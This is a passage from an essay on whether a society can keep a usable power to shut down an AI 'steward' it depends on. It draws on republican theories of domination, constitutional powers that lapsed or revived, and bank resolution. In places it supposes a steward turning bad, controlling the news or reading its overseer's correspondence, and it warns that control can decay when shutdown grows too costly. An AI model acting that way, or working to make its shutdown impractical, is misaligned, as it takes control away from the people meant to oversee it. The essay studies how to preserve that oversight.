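Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, object to a related theory that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere. Ingham and Lovett try to avoid this by ignoring some possibilities. They describe two friends who share a house. One could lock the other in, but he would go to prison for it, so only a deranged person would do it. People can ignore that possibility because nobody would act differently if it became common knowledge that he is not such a person. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

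Ingham and Lovett contrast this with a wife under traditional family law, whose husband could forbid her to take a job. She may be certain that he never would, but employers who aren't certain will not bother to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. People would act differently if his goodwill were common knowledge. His power therefore matters even if she sees no chance of his using it. Similarly, a shopkeeper might refuse Marta credit because he can't be sure the owner will keep her on.

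For a steward that stays in office for decades, the two camps disagree less in practice than these examples suggest. If a steward has an independent 1% chance of turning bad each year, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 40%. Someone who cares only about probability should still want a usable control, since without one a bad steward could remain in office indefinitely.

### Would people use it if the steward turned bad?

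A better test than Kolodny's is whether people would stop the steward if its conduct changed while their ordinary concerns, the fallback and the losses from a shutdown stayed the same. Kolodny's test changes people's will instead, so it detects only formal control.

Whether such a control prevents domination depends on how bad the conduct is. Marta would stay if the owner told her to wear a costume, and probably also if he told her how to vote. She would leave if he cut her wages below what she needed to eat, because staying would be no better. One could assess the control over a steward by starting with a minor abuse and considering worse ones until reaching one that would lead people to use the control. The milder that abuse is, the more usable the control.

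In Ingham and Lovett's model, a person has the ability to frustrate someone's choice if she would intervene when she cared enough about it relative to the cost. Cost alone never removes this ability, since a Marta who cared enough about costumes would rather starve than wear one. But hardly anyone cares that much, so the owner can safely ignore the possibility. For citizens to control their officials, Ingham and Lovett also require them to care enough to be prepared to use their power, which they call virtue. If the cost of shutting down an AI steward is prohibitive, people still have the ability to do it, but controlling the steward would take more virtue than they are likely to have.

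The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the answer while the steward is behaving well, and people may be poor judges of what they would do in a crisis. It also assumes that they would notice bad conduct, which is doubtful if the harm is gradual or the steward controls the news.

### Power grids, contentment and droughts

Dependence alone isn't domination. People depend on a power grid as much as Marta depends on the cannery, and nobody thinks the grid dominates them. Republicans agree, because they hold that only an agent can dominate anyone. A grid can't decide to cut off a critic, but the company that runs it might, and an AI steward is more like the company than the grid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible case of mastery by something that isn't an agent, in which an algorithm controls warehouse workers' hours and jobs, usually with no way for them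 to contest its decisions. If the algorithm isn't an agent, those workers can still complain about the company that put it in charge.

Intimate relationships pose a similar problem. *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination* observes that they expose people to suffering they would not otherwise face, and that this vulnerability seems to have the same structure as workplace domination. Yet few people want to conclude that every happy marriage involves domination. Laws against domestic violence leave spouses as dependent on each other as before, but they limit how either can exploit that dependence. Similar limits could protect people who depend on a steward.

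People may have left the switch alone because they are content, just as Marta may have stayed for twenty years because she likes packing fish. A steward that has served people well for that long may deserve to stay. But Lovett and Pettit require protection to hold even if the person's own preferences change, or the powerful party's do. Marta's contentment doesn't show how much say she would have if her employer changed, or if she had a child and no longer wanted the night shift.

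Contentment can also weaken the control itself. Lovett and Pettit worry about democracies where bread and circuses have made people so apathetic that few would join a protest against constitutional abuse. Michael Thompson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a community's norms and institutions can shape people's reasoning until they regard the power over them as legitimate. An AI steward that ran the schools and chose the news could do this without intending to. But people may also be satisfied because their steward is good, and the counterfactual test allows them to approve of it as long as they would act if it turned bad.

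Whether the owner dominates Marta may also depend on whether anyone imposed the cost. If a drought ruined every farm on the island, the owner is not to blame for her lack of alternatives, but he still has the power that the drought gave him. Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger who finds someone alone in a park at night dominates that person for the moment, even though he did not cause their isolation. Dorothea Gädeke disagrees. She counts such power as domination only where the social order gives the two unequal standing. Even on her view, starving workers would have grounds to complain about a law that let cannery owners do as they liked with them.

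In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit concedes that a state's continued existence does not impose its will on anyone or dominate them, because the state has no acceptable alternative to remaining in existence. The same could be true of a steward whose removal would cause a famine. People could then object to how it used its position, but not to its staying. Who made removal so harmful matters more for deciding who should pay to reduce that harm than for deciding whether the steward dominates people by staying.

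The steward may also need people, as the owner needs somebody to pack the fish. Andreas Schmidt has argued that two equally matched gunslingers dominate each other, since either could kill the other. In response, Lovett dropped his requirement that domination involve unequal power. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but don't dominate each other, because he thinks domination requires unequal status. Whoever is right, mutual dependence should discourage the worst abuses. But the owner can replace Marta much more easily than she can replace him. He can't replace the whole workforce, so the workers have real bargaining power only if they act together. A steward would probably also need people collectively rather than individually, and Kulveit and colleagues argued that it might need them less each year.

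Full shutdown may be unnecessary if partial controls work well. Lovett (2012) imagines a society in which one group holds all the power, and the others persuade it to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the powerful, but Lovett thinks they reduce domination because the rulers can no longer do as they please. Laws against unfair dismissal and a strong union would help Marta greatly, even if quitting still meant starvation. The equivalents for a steward would be overrides, published rules and courts that hear appeals.

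Partial controls such as overrides fail when the steward ignores them. In Lovett and Pettit's account, people control a democratic government on two levels. They vote, campaign and go to court, and if the government stops respecting those procedures, they can turn to constitutional resistance. Overriding a steward is comparable to voting or suing, while shutting it down is comparable to resistance. If the steward were obedient, it would always accept an override, so people could rely almost entirely on partial controls. But if the company that owned the steward took over the courts, or the rules themselves were unjust, people would need a usable way to stop the steward.

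### Where a society differs from Marta

When Marta quits, the cannery carries on without her, but when a society shuts down its steward, the steward's rule ends for everybody, including those who wanted to keep it. A shutdown is therefore more like a strike that closes the cannery, which threatens the owner more than one worker quitting but also harms people who had no part in the decision. Marta may choose to go hungry for the sake of her dignity, but the hospital board has no right to make the same choice for a patient on a ventilator, and it might refuse a shutdown even if it would accept the risk for its own members.

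Marta could ask the state for a basic income, but a whole society has no higher authority to ask. A small country might still get help from its neighbours. Unlike Marta, a society can use taxes to rebuild its fallback over ten years while the steward keeps working, which would make a shutdown bearable again. The harm a shutdown would do is more alarming if the steward or its owner can block that rebuilding.

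Even if the society as a whole could withstand a shutdown, some of its members might still be dominated. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in the group. A rich majority might easily do without the steward but have no reason to object to how it treats a poor village. The village would then have almost no protection, even if everyone else could readily use the switch.

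### A people strong enough to stop anyone

Marta also decides alone, whereas a shutdown might need the agreement of millions. Simpson argues that a people able to act together in this way would itself threaten freedom. On Pettit's theory, the state dominates citizens unless they can resist it. But citizens who could resist a state together could also overpower any single person. Their good intentions make no difference because, on this theory, only checks from outside the will of the powerful count.

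Simpson's example has three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. All three are kind and leave him in peace. Simpson argues that the slave still does as he likes only with their joint permission, and has the same reason to flatter them as he would a single master. Everyone who lives among other people faces possible coalitions like this, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue.

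Simpson argues that a crowd can have power even without a plan. In his example, a group of holidaymakers see a swimmer in trouble. They could rescue him by forming a human chain, although none could do it alone and nobody has yet taken anyone's hand. If the crowd already has the power to rescue a swimmer, it presumably has the power to attack one too.

Ingham and Lovett answer with a simple game. Two people can block a third person's choice only if both pay a cost, and each would gain more than that cost if they succeeded. Each acts only if they expect the other to act, however much they care. Ingham and Lovett say that when neither expects the other to act, the two have no real ability to interfere and are a "mere multitude". Customers in a restaurant who would like to keep a newcomer out are usually in this position. Citizens of a well-ordered republic can instead be a "latent team", because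 its institutions and political culture give them reason to expect that others will join in.

Lovett and Pettit say that a group can act only if its members want the same thing, know that they all want it, and know of a way to do it together. Random neighbours who might each like to attack a woman on her evening run normally meet neither of the last two conditions. Citizens who are used to defending their constitution may meet both when the government abuses its power. Lovett and Pettit add that the norms that help people unite against a government also make it hard for them to gang up on one person.

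This is a convincing answer to Simpson's claim that republican freedom is impossible, but it is discouraging for a shutdown that needs mass agreement. If people's power consists largely of expectations about each other, they can lose it without any change in the law. Lovett and Pettit accept that a well-functioning democracy will rarely trigger constitutional resistance, so there will be no routine arrangements for it. They hope that civic groups and the memory of past protests will give people a blueprint. A society that has never shut down a steward has no such memory. Ingham and Lovett note that the subjects of Europe's old monarchies could have controlled their rulers by threatening revolution, but normally had no way to coordinate, and successful revolutions were rare.

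Coordination is even harder when people would lose a lot by shutting the steward down. In one version of the two-person game, stopping the steward would save each person from a harm of 100 but deprive each of services worth D. Anyone who takes part also loses 9, in wages or through punishment, even if the attempt fails. Success is then worth 100 − D to each person, who should join only if the chance that the other joins is more than 9/(100 − D). That threshold is 10% when D is 10 and 45% when D is 80. When D is 95, success is worth only 5, so neither person should join even if the other is certain to.

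The odds get worse with more people. Suppose ten people must all act. If each is 90% likely to act, the chance that any one of them will be joined by all nine others is about 39%. That is enough when D is 10 but not when D is 80, even though all ten would be better off if the steward stopped.

A binding referendum would help a great deal, because voting takes almost no effort and people wouldn't have to worry about acting alone. It would not reduce D, and someone other than the steward would have to count the votes.

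The alternative is to give the switch to a small group. This solves the coordination problem but brings back Simpson's worry, since anyone who can stop a service that everyone needs can threaten to stop it to get their way. The higher D is for everyone else, the more they will concede, at least if the people holding the switch do not depend on the service themselves. A hospital board whose members all had private doctors would have power over its patients much like the cannery owner's over Marta. Simpson mentions, for another purpose, a nuclear strike that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at the same time. A shutdown could work the same way, with patients choosing some of the key-holders. Each extra key-holder makes blackmail harder but is also one more person who might refuse to turn their key when the steward has to be stopped.

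## Constitutional case histories: powers that lapsed and powers that revived

No society has lived under an AI steward long enough to show what happens when the power to shut it down goes unused, so this section looks at constitutional powers instead. Many constitutions let a monarch, governor or minister block a law or dismiss a government, and some of these powers have gone unused for a century or more. In the cases below, the holder of the power corresponds to the public, and the government or legislature it can stop corresponds to the AI steward.

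### How British monarchs lost their veto

A bill that passes both Houses of the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch gives it royal assent. The last monarch to refuse assent was Queen Anne, who rejected a bill to organise a militia in Scotland on 11 March 1708. News had arrived that a French fleet was carrying her half-brother James Stuart, the Catholic claimant to the throne, towards the Scottish coast, and her ministers advised her to refuse because they feared that a Scottish militia might fight on his side.

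Anne was doing what her ministers wanted, so her refusal is poor evidence that she could have overruled them. William III had refused several bills on his own initiative in the 1690s, and this caused him political trouble. In 1693 he refused a bill to guarantee regular elections. But he needed money from the House of Commons for a long war with France, and in 1694 he accepted a very similar bill. Disuse can't explain why he gave way, because the veto was then in regular use.

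His successors became more dependent still. After 1689 Parliament usually authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who fell out with it for long would have had an army he could neither pay nor lawfully punish for mutiny. In 1760 George III gave up the Crown's main hereditary revenues in exchange for a fixed annual grant. Monarchs also needed ministers who could get taxes and bills through the Commons, and few politicians could ever do that. In February 1746 George II wanted to replace Henry Pelham's ministry, and Pelham and his colleagues resigned together. The king's preferred replacements could not find enough men to serve with them, and Pelham was back in office within days.

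For a while kings could manage without the veto. In 1783 George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for his ministers' India Bill as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, the king dismissed the ministry, and William Pitt the Younger took over and won the next election. But this worked only when the king had a replacement who could form a government and win a majority. George IV hated the bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament, and in March 1829 he parted with his ministers rather than accept it. He took them back that evening because he knew nobody else could form a government, and he signed the bill in April. William IV removed a ministry in 1834, but its replacement failed to win a majority at the election and lasted only until the following spring.

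Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. Parliament had never repealed the royal veto, but Bagehot took it for granted that the power was gone.

George V was less certain. The Parliament Act of 1911 had left the Lords able to delay most bills but not block them. The Liberal government then introduced a bill for Home Rule, or self-government, in Ireland, and Protestants in Ulster began arming to resist it. Andrew Bonar Law, leader of the Conservative opposition, told the King in 1912 that his veto had been dead only while the Lords stood as a buffer between him and the Commons, and that the government had destroyed the buffer. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, replied in a memorandum the next year that monarchs had followed their ministers' advice for two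 centuries, and that a king who stopped doing so would turn the Crown into a football for the parties.

The King considered refusing seriously enough to seek legal advice. He concluded that he should refuse only if he had convincing evidence that it would avert a national disaster, or at least calm the country, and he had none. He signed the bill in September 1914, after war had broken out in Europe, together with an Act that suspended it.

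George V was weighing much the same things as the hospital board. If he had refused assent, Asquith would probably have resigned, and because no other leader had a majority in the Commons, the parties would have fought an election over the monarchy itself. Those risks came from dependence, and disuse added another that William III never had to consider. MPs in 1693 were furious when he refused a bill, but they knew that kings did this. By 1914 nobody alive had seen a refusal, and many voters would have taken one for a coup.

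Dependence therefore seems to have caused most of the early weakening of the royal veto, and disuse then made it hard to reverse. A later king who had recovered his own revenues, or found a popular party willing to govern for him, would still have been the first since Anne to refuse a bill. If the same holds for an AI steward, the people with the right to order a shutdown may still not dare to, even after society rebuilds a fallback it has neglected for decades.

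The British veto has still not quite lapsed in law. During the Brexit disputes of 2019, lawyers argued over whether ministers could advise the Queen to refuse a bill that the Commons had passed against the government's wishes. Such a refusal would have rested on ministers' advice, as Anne's did, but ministers never asked for one.

### What counts as desuetude

Desuetude is the loss of a legal power's force through long, conscious disuse, although its text still stands. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert has worked out the idea most fully for written constitutions. Albert (2019), in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, gives seven marks of it:

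1. Office-holders leave a written rule unused for a long time, and this informally rearranges the constitution.
2. They expressly repudiate the rule.
3. An unwritten rule replaces it and sets a standard for future conduct.
4. The unwritten rule becomes binding, although nobody enacted it.
5. Later office-holders follow it knowingly, because they believe their predecessors' deliberate choice binds them.
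6. Lawyers and politicians generally come to understand the constitution in this way.
7. The old rule stays in the text.

This definition of desuetude excludes the British veto, since Britain has no codified constitution. Albert uses the broader word "atrophy" for decay that can happen with or without one. He also distinguishes desuetude from dormancy, where a power goes unused because its designers meant it for rare occasions. His example is the Australian governor-general's power to dismiss a government.

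A power to shut down an AI steward would be meant to stay dormant, so a long period of non-use should not by itself count against it. If a hospital board merely forgot to hold drills, its power would not meet Albert's second test for desuetude, because the board would have repudiated nothing. The power would come closer to desuetude if the board's chair announced that no responsible board would ever switch off the scheduler, and later chairs treated that as a rule. Forgetting damages the board's practical ability to shut the scheduler down but may leave its legal right intact. Repudiation can destroy that right even while the old staff could still run the wards by telephone.

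### Canada's disallowance and reservation

Albert's own example is Canada, whose 1867 constitution lets the federal government strike down, or "disallow", a provincial law. It also lets a province's lieutenant governor, the Crown's representative there, "reserve" a bill, which then becomes law only if the federal government approves it. Albert counts 112 disallowances, the last in 1943, and 69 reservations. As late as 1938, the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that both powers were valid.

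After the war Canadians came to see the provinces as Ottawa's equals rather than its subordinates. A federal government that disallowed a provincial law would now risk losing votes in that province at the next federal election. It can instead object by referring a question to the Supreme Court for an opinion, which Albert sees as filling the gap the old powers left. By 1990, 84% of all such references had concerned disputes about federalism.

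Reservation was last used in 1961, when Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan, reserved a bill about mineral contracts without consulting Ottawa. John Diefenbaker's federal government was surprised and approved the bill within weeks. Albert, relying on a count published in 1955, gives 1937 as the last use. One official could therefore still start the procedure twenty-four years after its previous use, but he needed the federal government's support and did not get it.

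When Ontario nearly halved the size of Toronto's city council in 2018, the council asked the federal government to use disallowance, its power to annul provincial laws. The federal government declined, although the constitutional text granting that power had not changed since 1867.

### Fear, habit and the presidential electors

Albert traces desuetude to constitutional conventions. *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule 2013) defines these as unwritten rules that political actors widely acknowledge and regularly follow out of a sense of obligation. That sense is thin when politicians follow a rule because they fear blame, retaliation or defeat at the polls, and thick when they believe following it is right, sometimes so deeply that they never consider breaking it. Vermeule adds that outsiders often can't tell the two apart, because politicians who are only afraid usually claim to be acting on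 principle.

A board that holds back from a shutdown because it fears blame still weighs that blame against the likely harm, and it will act once the harm is bad enough. But if it no longer occurs to the board that it can stop the steward, it never makes that comparison, and no amount of harm will trigger a shutdown.

One of Vermeule's examples was a safeguard in the American constitution. The framers expected the members of the Electoral College, who formally choose the president, to use their own judgement. By the middle of the nineteenth century a firm convention bound them to vote for their party's candidate. In 2016 a group of electors tried to revive the old power to keep Donald Trump out of office. They needed 37 Republican electors to desert him, and two did. The constitutional text had not changed, and some electors plainly thought they were facing the emergency it was written for.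 But few voters would have accepted the result, and no elector had much reason to expect 36 others to join. In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed states to punish electors who break their pledges.

Vermeule thinks courts should recognise but not enforce a convention that rests only on practice, a position he finds in Britain and the Commonwealth. The standard illustration is a 1981 Canadian case in which a majority of the judges found that a convention required provincial consent to certain constitutional changes, but declined to enforce it. On this view, a board that shut down a steward after decades of restraint would be breaking a custom but not the law.

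American scholars disagree about how far practice can shape constitutional law. Issacharoff and Morrison, in *Constitution by Convention*, argue that settled practice helps determine what that law is. Prakash, in *Against Constitution by Convention*, answers that politicians are only the people's temporary agents, so they cannot take powers that nobody gave them or give away the ones they hold. Prakash's view suits a shutdown power because the right belongs to the patients and a negligent board should not be able to lose it for them, though preserving the right would not bring back the schedulers.

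### Monarchs who did refuse

In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg told his prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, that he could not in good conscience assent to a bill legalising euthanasia. At the time, the constitution required him to approve laws as well as promulgate them. Juncker's party had mostly opposed the bill, but parliament began amending the constitution within days, and by March 2009 the Grand Duke no longer had to approve laws, only to promulgate them. The euthanasia law took effect the same month.

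King Baudouin of Belgium had similarly refused to sign an abortion law in 1990. His ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, and parliament restored him about a day and a half later.

Both countries could easily do without the monarch's consent, so each refusal left the monarch weaker than raising no objection would have. Henri's power had survived partly because he hadn't provoked anyone into removing it. People with the power to shut down a popular steward could make the same mistake. If they used it over an issue where most of the public agreed with the steward, the legislature might well take that power away.

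In Liechtenstein, by contrast, 64% of voters approved a constitution in 2003 that enlarged the prince's powers, after Prince Hans-Adam II threatened to move to Austria if they refused. His son Alois, by then regent, said in 2011 that he would refuse to legalise abortion. When campaigners proposed letting a referendum override the princely veto, 76% of voters rejected the idea. A hereditary veto can evidently stay usable in a modern democracy if enough people want it to. Some voters may have wanted it for fear of losing the prince, in which case the veto's holder gained from their dependence on him.

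### Australia, 1975

The governor-general, who represents the Crown in Australia, has "reserve powers", which he may use without or against his ministers' advice. Under the constitution, ministers hold office at his pleasure. By 1975 the constitution had been in force for 74 years, and no governor-general had dismissed a prime minister.

In October 1975 Australia's opposition used the Senate to hold up the money that Gough Whitlam's Labor government needed to run the country. Whitlam refused to call a general election and insisted that the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, had to follow a prime minister's advice. Funds would have run short within weeks. Kerr privately consulted the chief justice, who told him he had the power to dismiss Whitlam. On 11 November Kerr did so and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that Fraser secure the money and advise an election.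 The Senate passed the funds that afternoon. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both chambers anyway. In December Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House.

Kerr had given Whitlam no warning because he feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him first. An overseer who can be removed at the request of the party he oversees may have to act by surprise or not at all, and it is hard to surprise an AI steward that handles the overseer's correspondence.

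The dismissal succeeded because removing the government caused little disruption. The opposition was ready to govern, the civil service carried on under new ministers, and voters could decide the matter at an election within five weeks. But crowds jeered Kerr for the rest of his term, and he left office early, in 1977. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since. It is hard to say whether the 1975 dismissal made the power more usable, by proving that it exists, or less usable, by showing future governors-general what happened to Kerr.

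### Scotland, 2023

Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998, the law that created the Scottish Parliament, lets a British minister stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent. One ground for doing so is that the bill modifies the law as it applies to matters reserved to Westminster, and the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that this would harm how that law works. No minister used the power for more than twenty years.

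In December 2022 the Scottish Parliament voted by 86 to 39 to make it easier for people to change their legal sex. Alister Jack, the Scottish secretary, blocked the bill in January 2023, arguing that it would interfere with equality law across Great Britain. The Scottish government challenged the block in court, but Lady Haldane ruled that December that Jack had acted lawfully. The government decided not to appeal.

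Nobody argued that the power had lapsed through disuse, and that would have been hard to argue about a provision so detailed, with its own deadline and tests. It was also easy to use. Jack had to sign an order and give reasons, and the existing law then continued without bringing down a government or stopping any service. Polls at the time found more Scots against the bill's main changes than for them. Section 35 is in effect an override, and its use here was much as one would expect for an override that is easy to use.

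### The return of Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, in force since 1982, lets a legislature declare that a law will operate "notwithstanding" some Charter rights, including freedom of religion and the right to equality. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Quebec used the clause freely from the start. Governments elsewhere rarely used it, and Albert (2018) wrote a chapter on its disuse and how to revive it.

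Politicians were already reviving the notwithstanding clause. Saskatchewan invoked it in 2018 to protect the funding of its Catholic schools, and Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, threatened to do so that September in a dispute over Toronto's council. Quebec used it in 2019 for Bill 21, which forbids public officials in positions of authority to wear religious symbols. Ontario used it in 2021 for limits on election advertising, Saskatchewan in 2023 for rules on pupils' names and pronouns, and Alberta in 2025 to end a teachers' strike.

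Each use made the next one easier, because governments saw that voters seldom punished it. The exception was Ontario in November 2022, when Ford used the clause to ban a strike by school workers. Other unions threatened to walk out in support, and he offered to repeal the law four days after passing it. So using the clause had become much less politically risky, but an organised public could make it risky again.

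On 27 November 2026, six of the seven judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) held that Quebec had validly used the notwithstanding clause in Bill 21. According to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026), the chief justice wrote that a legislature needs no prior court ruling or substantive justification to use the clause, which means it can do so before anyone has challenged the law. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, regards Quebec's early use of the clause as an implicit admission that Bill 21 breached the Charter. All seven judges did find one breach, ruling that the ban on face coverings could not apply to members of Quebec's legislature because the clause does not cover democratic rights.

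It is less clear whether judges may declare that a law violates the Charter even though the clause keeps it in force. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal had said they could (Langlois, *UR Pride case*, 2026), and CBA National Magazine reports that a 4–3 majority of the Supreme Court agreed. Hartery (*Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, 2026) doubts that this settles the question. Of the four judges in the majority, only Justice Kasirer had to decide the point, because the other three would have struck the law down on other grounds. Nine judges will hear Saskatchewan's appeal on the question in March 2027.

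Lawyers interviewed for *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) already expect more challenges. A declaration would not stop a law, but voters would learn from it before the next election that their government was violating people's rights, which would make using the clause politically riskier.

### Why some powers revived and others did not

The table compares the main cases. Its entries on cost and public backing are judgements about the moment when somebody used the power or seriously considered using it.

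| Power | Cost of using it | Text | Public backing | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British royal veto, 1914 | Very high: no alternative ministry, monarchy at risk | None; ancient custom | Deeply split | Persuasion, after the Lords lost their veto | Not used |
| Canadian disallowance since 1943 | High: votes lost in the province | Clear | Weak | References to the Supreme Court | Lapsed |
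| Luxembourg's assent, 2008 | Loss of the power itself | Clear | Weak | None | Removed |
| Australian dismissal, 1975 | Low for the country, high for Kerr | Broad | Strong, as the election showed | Waiting for one side to give way | Worked |
| Section 35, Scotland, 2023 | Low | Clear and detailed | Fairly strong | Challenging the bill in court | Worked |
| Notwithstanding clause since 2018 | Low and falling, except in 2022 | Clear | Mixed | Ordinary defence of the law in court | Revived |

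Clear text did not preserve disallowance or the Grand Duke's assent, but it may matter more once somebody has decided to act. Jack could cite a statute whose conditions he could try to satisfy, and Quebec's lawyers could show that their legislature had followed the wording of section 33. George V, had he refused assent, would have had to rely on a precedent from 1708 in which the Queen had agreed with her ministers. Careful drafting won't give anyone the nerve to use a shutdown power, but it is worth doing because it helps the holder defend that use in court.

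The length of disuse is also a poor guide. The Australian power worked after 74 years, while Bastedo's reservation failed after 24. What the country would fall back on separates these two cases better. Kerr could appoint Fraser as prime minister, but Bastedo's reservation left the decision to a federal government that didn't want it. When Jack used his power, the existing law on legal sex stayed in force. In the terms of the hospital network, powers revived when F was high and T was low.

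Public backing mattered in nearly every case, but it depends in part on having a workable fallback. Australians could vote for Fraser partly because he was available to replace Whitlam. If Whitlam's removal had left nobody able to run the Treasury, the same voters might soon have wanted Whitlam back.

When an easier substitute for a power exists, disuse of that power is harmless as long as the substitute works. George III didn't need his veto as long as he could use the Lords instead, and Ottawa doesn't need disallowance when the Supreme Court will hear its complaint. But people may turn to the old power just after the substitute fails, as Bonar Law did in 1912, and by then it may be too weak to help. Overrides could have the same effect on shutdown. If a society handles every disagreement with its steward by overriding single decisions, it will have little reason to think about stopping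 the whole system until an override fails.

Powers probably also last longer when they are useful to people who hold office in ordinary times. Canada's history fits this explanation, since the disallowance power, which restrained provincial governments, lapsed, while the notwithstanding clause, which freed them, came back into use. A steward's shutdown switch has no such regular users unless somebody's career depends on keeping it ready.

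### How far the comparison reaches

These cases are all famous because something dramatic happened. Nobody has a full list of dormant constitutional powers, so the cases can show how a power lapses or revives, but not how often. Liechtenstein and Luxembourg, both small monarchies, had similar disputes three years apart that ended differently, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting the next one.

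A power can also go unused because it is working. Pitt resigned in 1801 because George III would not accept Catholic emancipation, and the bill never reached the king. In 1829 it did, and George IV signed it. There were no vetoes in either year, though the veto power was strong in 1801 and nearly gone by 1829. Scottish ministers may similarly have trimmed bills for two decades to avoid section 35, as deterrence theory would predict.

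A monarch can refuse a bill just by saying so, which takes no practice or equipment. Constitutional history is therefore evidence about nerve, legitimacy and political dependence, but not about whether hospital staff can still allocate beds by hand. A shutdown power is more fragile than a royal veto because it also depends on practical skills and working equipment. It may have more legitimacy, though, since citizens who want to stop a harmful machine would have a better claim to be obeyed than a hereditary king who wanted to stop an elected parliament.

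The cases differ most in who gained when the power lapsed. The decline of the royal veto left control of Britain's laws to ministers who needed the support of the Commons and, as the vote widened, of most adults. Republicans can welcome that, because an unelected person lost a power over everybody else. The lapse of disallowance had more mixed results. The power was last used in 1943, to strike down an Alberta law against selling land to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a small religious community. Minorities in the provinces have since had to rely on the courts, whose protection provincial legislatures can now limit by invoking the notwithstanding clause.

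Albert observes that desuetude ends a rule in practice and leaves a gap. An elected chamber filled the gap in Britain, and the provinces and the Supreme Court filled it in Canada. If people lost the power to stop an AI steward, the steward or the company that owned it would most likely fill the gap, and voters could not remove either.

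## Bank failures: closing a firm that others depend on

Regulators close banks far more often than governors-general dismiss prime ministers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, handled about 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2014. It typically took over a bank on a Friday evening, and the branches reopened within days under another bank's name. Officials who close banks every few weeks keep the skill and nerve to do it.

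A few banks are called "too big to fail" because they are so large, and so many other firms rely on them, that closing them could stop payments and bankrupt healthy businesses. The authorities have a legal right to let these banks fail, but may fear the damage so much that they rescue them with public money instead. They then have formal control that they can hardly use. Banks are an unusually well-documented case of this problem because the prices of their debt are public and partly reflect whether lenders expect the authorities to go through with a closure.

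### How an expected rescue changes a bank

*Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020) describes the economy before 2008 as a hostage, with public money as the ransom. In the rescues of 2008 and 2009, shareholders generally lost their investment, but lenders got all their money back. Lenders had expected this, and before the crisis they charged giant banks only about 0.1 percentage points more than a nearly risk-free rate for a one-year loan, even though these banks had very little capital relative to their debts.

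A lender who expects the government to repay him has little reason to ask what the bank does with his money. Forssbæck and Nielsen studied 123 American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that riskier banks paid more on their subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. A higher chance of a bailout weakened this link, and this effect disappeared when they excluded the largest banks. In Canada, *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) found that the interest large banks paid on subordinated bonds varied with their own risk, while the interest on senior bonds did not vary significantly with it. This is weaker evidence that expected bailouts make lenders less attentive to risk, because senior lenders would lose less than subordinated ones even in an ordinary bankruptcy.

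Cheap borrowing gives a bank a reason to borrow more and grow, which makes it even harder to close. Hospitals could respond to an AI steward in much the same way. If they were sure that shutting down their scheduler would be too disruptive for any government to attempt, they would see little point in paying for a second one, and a shutdown would then be even more disruptive.

### Lehman and AIG

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy after the government declined to rescue it. The next day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government took almost 80% of the company. AIG had insured banks against losses on mortgage investments, and the banks stood to lose that protection if AIG failed.

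Officials later said that AIG could pledge its healthy insurance businesses as collateral for a loan, whereas Lehman had too little collateral for them to lend to it legally. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records and concluded that Lehman did have enough. A sale to Barclays, a British bank, had also fallen through that weekend. Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive it.

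*Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) repeats a common suspicion that the AIG rescue was an indirect rescue of Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that had bought a lot of AIG's insurance. The paper's models show that saving the largest bank directly may be a poor use of public money. Supporting the firms around a failing bank can be cheaper, and sometimes so can letting the bank go bankrupt.

Lehman's failure did great damage partly because few people had expected the government to allow it. *The Lehman Brothers Effect and Bankruptcy Cascades* (2010) distinguishes the direct losses of Lehman's creditors from the shock of learning that the government would let a major firm fail, after which "no one felt protected anymore". The paper gives a stylised model of this shock but does not measure it. Still, the first use of a neglected power can plausibly do more harm than later uses, because people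 have arranged their affairs assuming that nobody will use it.

The American authorities could rescue Lehman or let it collapse, but they had no safe way to wind it down. Duffie argues that enormous bankruptcy costs were unavoidable because nobody had developed the tools to wind down a large bank safely.

### Building a way to close a large bank

In November 2011 the G20 governments endorsed an international standard for "resolution", which means managing a bank's failure so that essential services continue and investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses. The standard came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In terms of the shutdown cost, the reforms were meant to raise F, the value of the fallback, and lower T, the cost of changing over.

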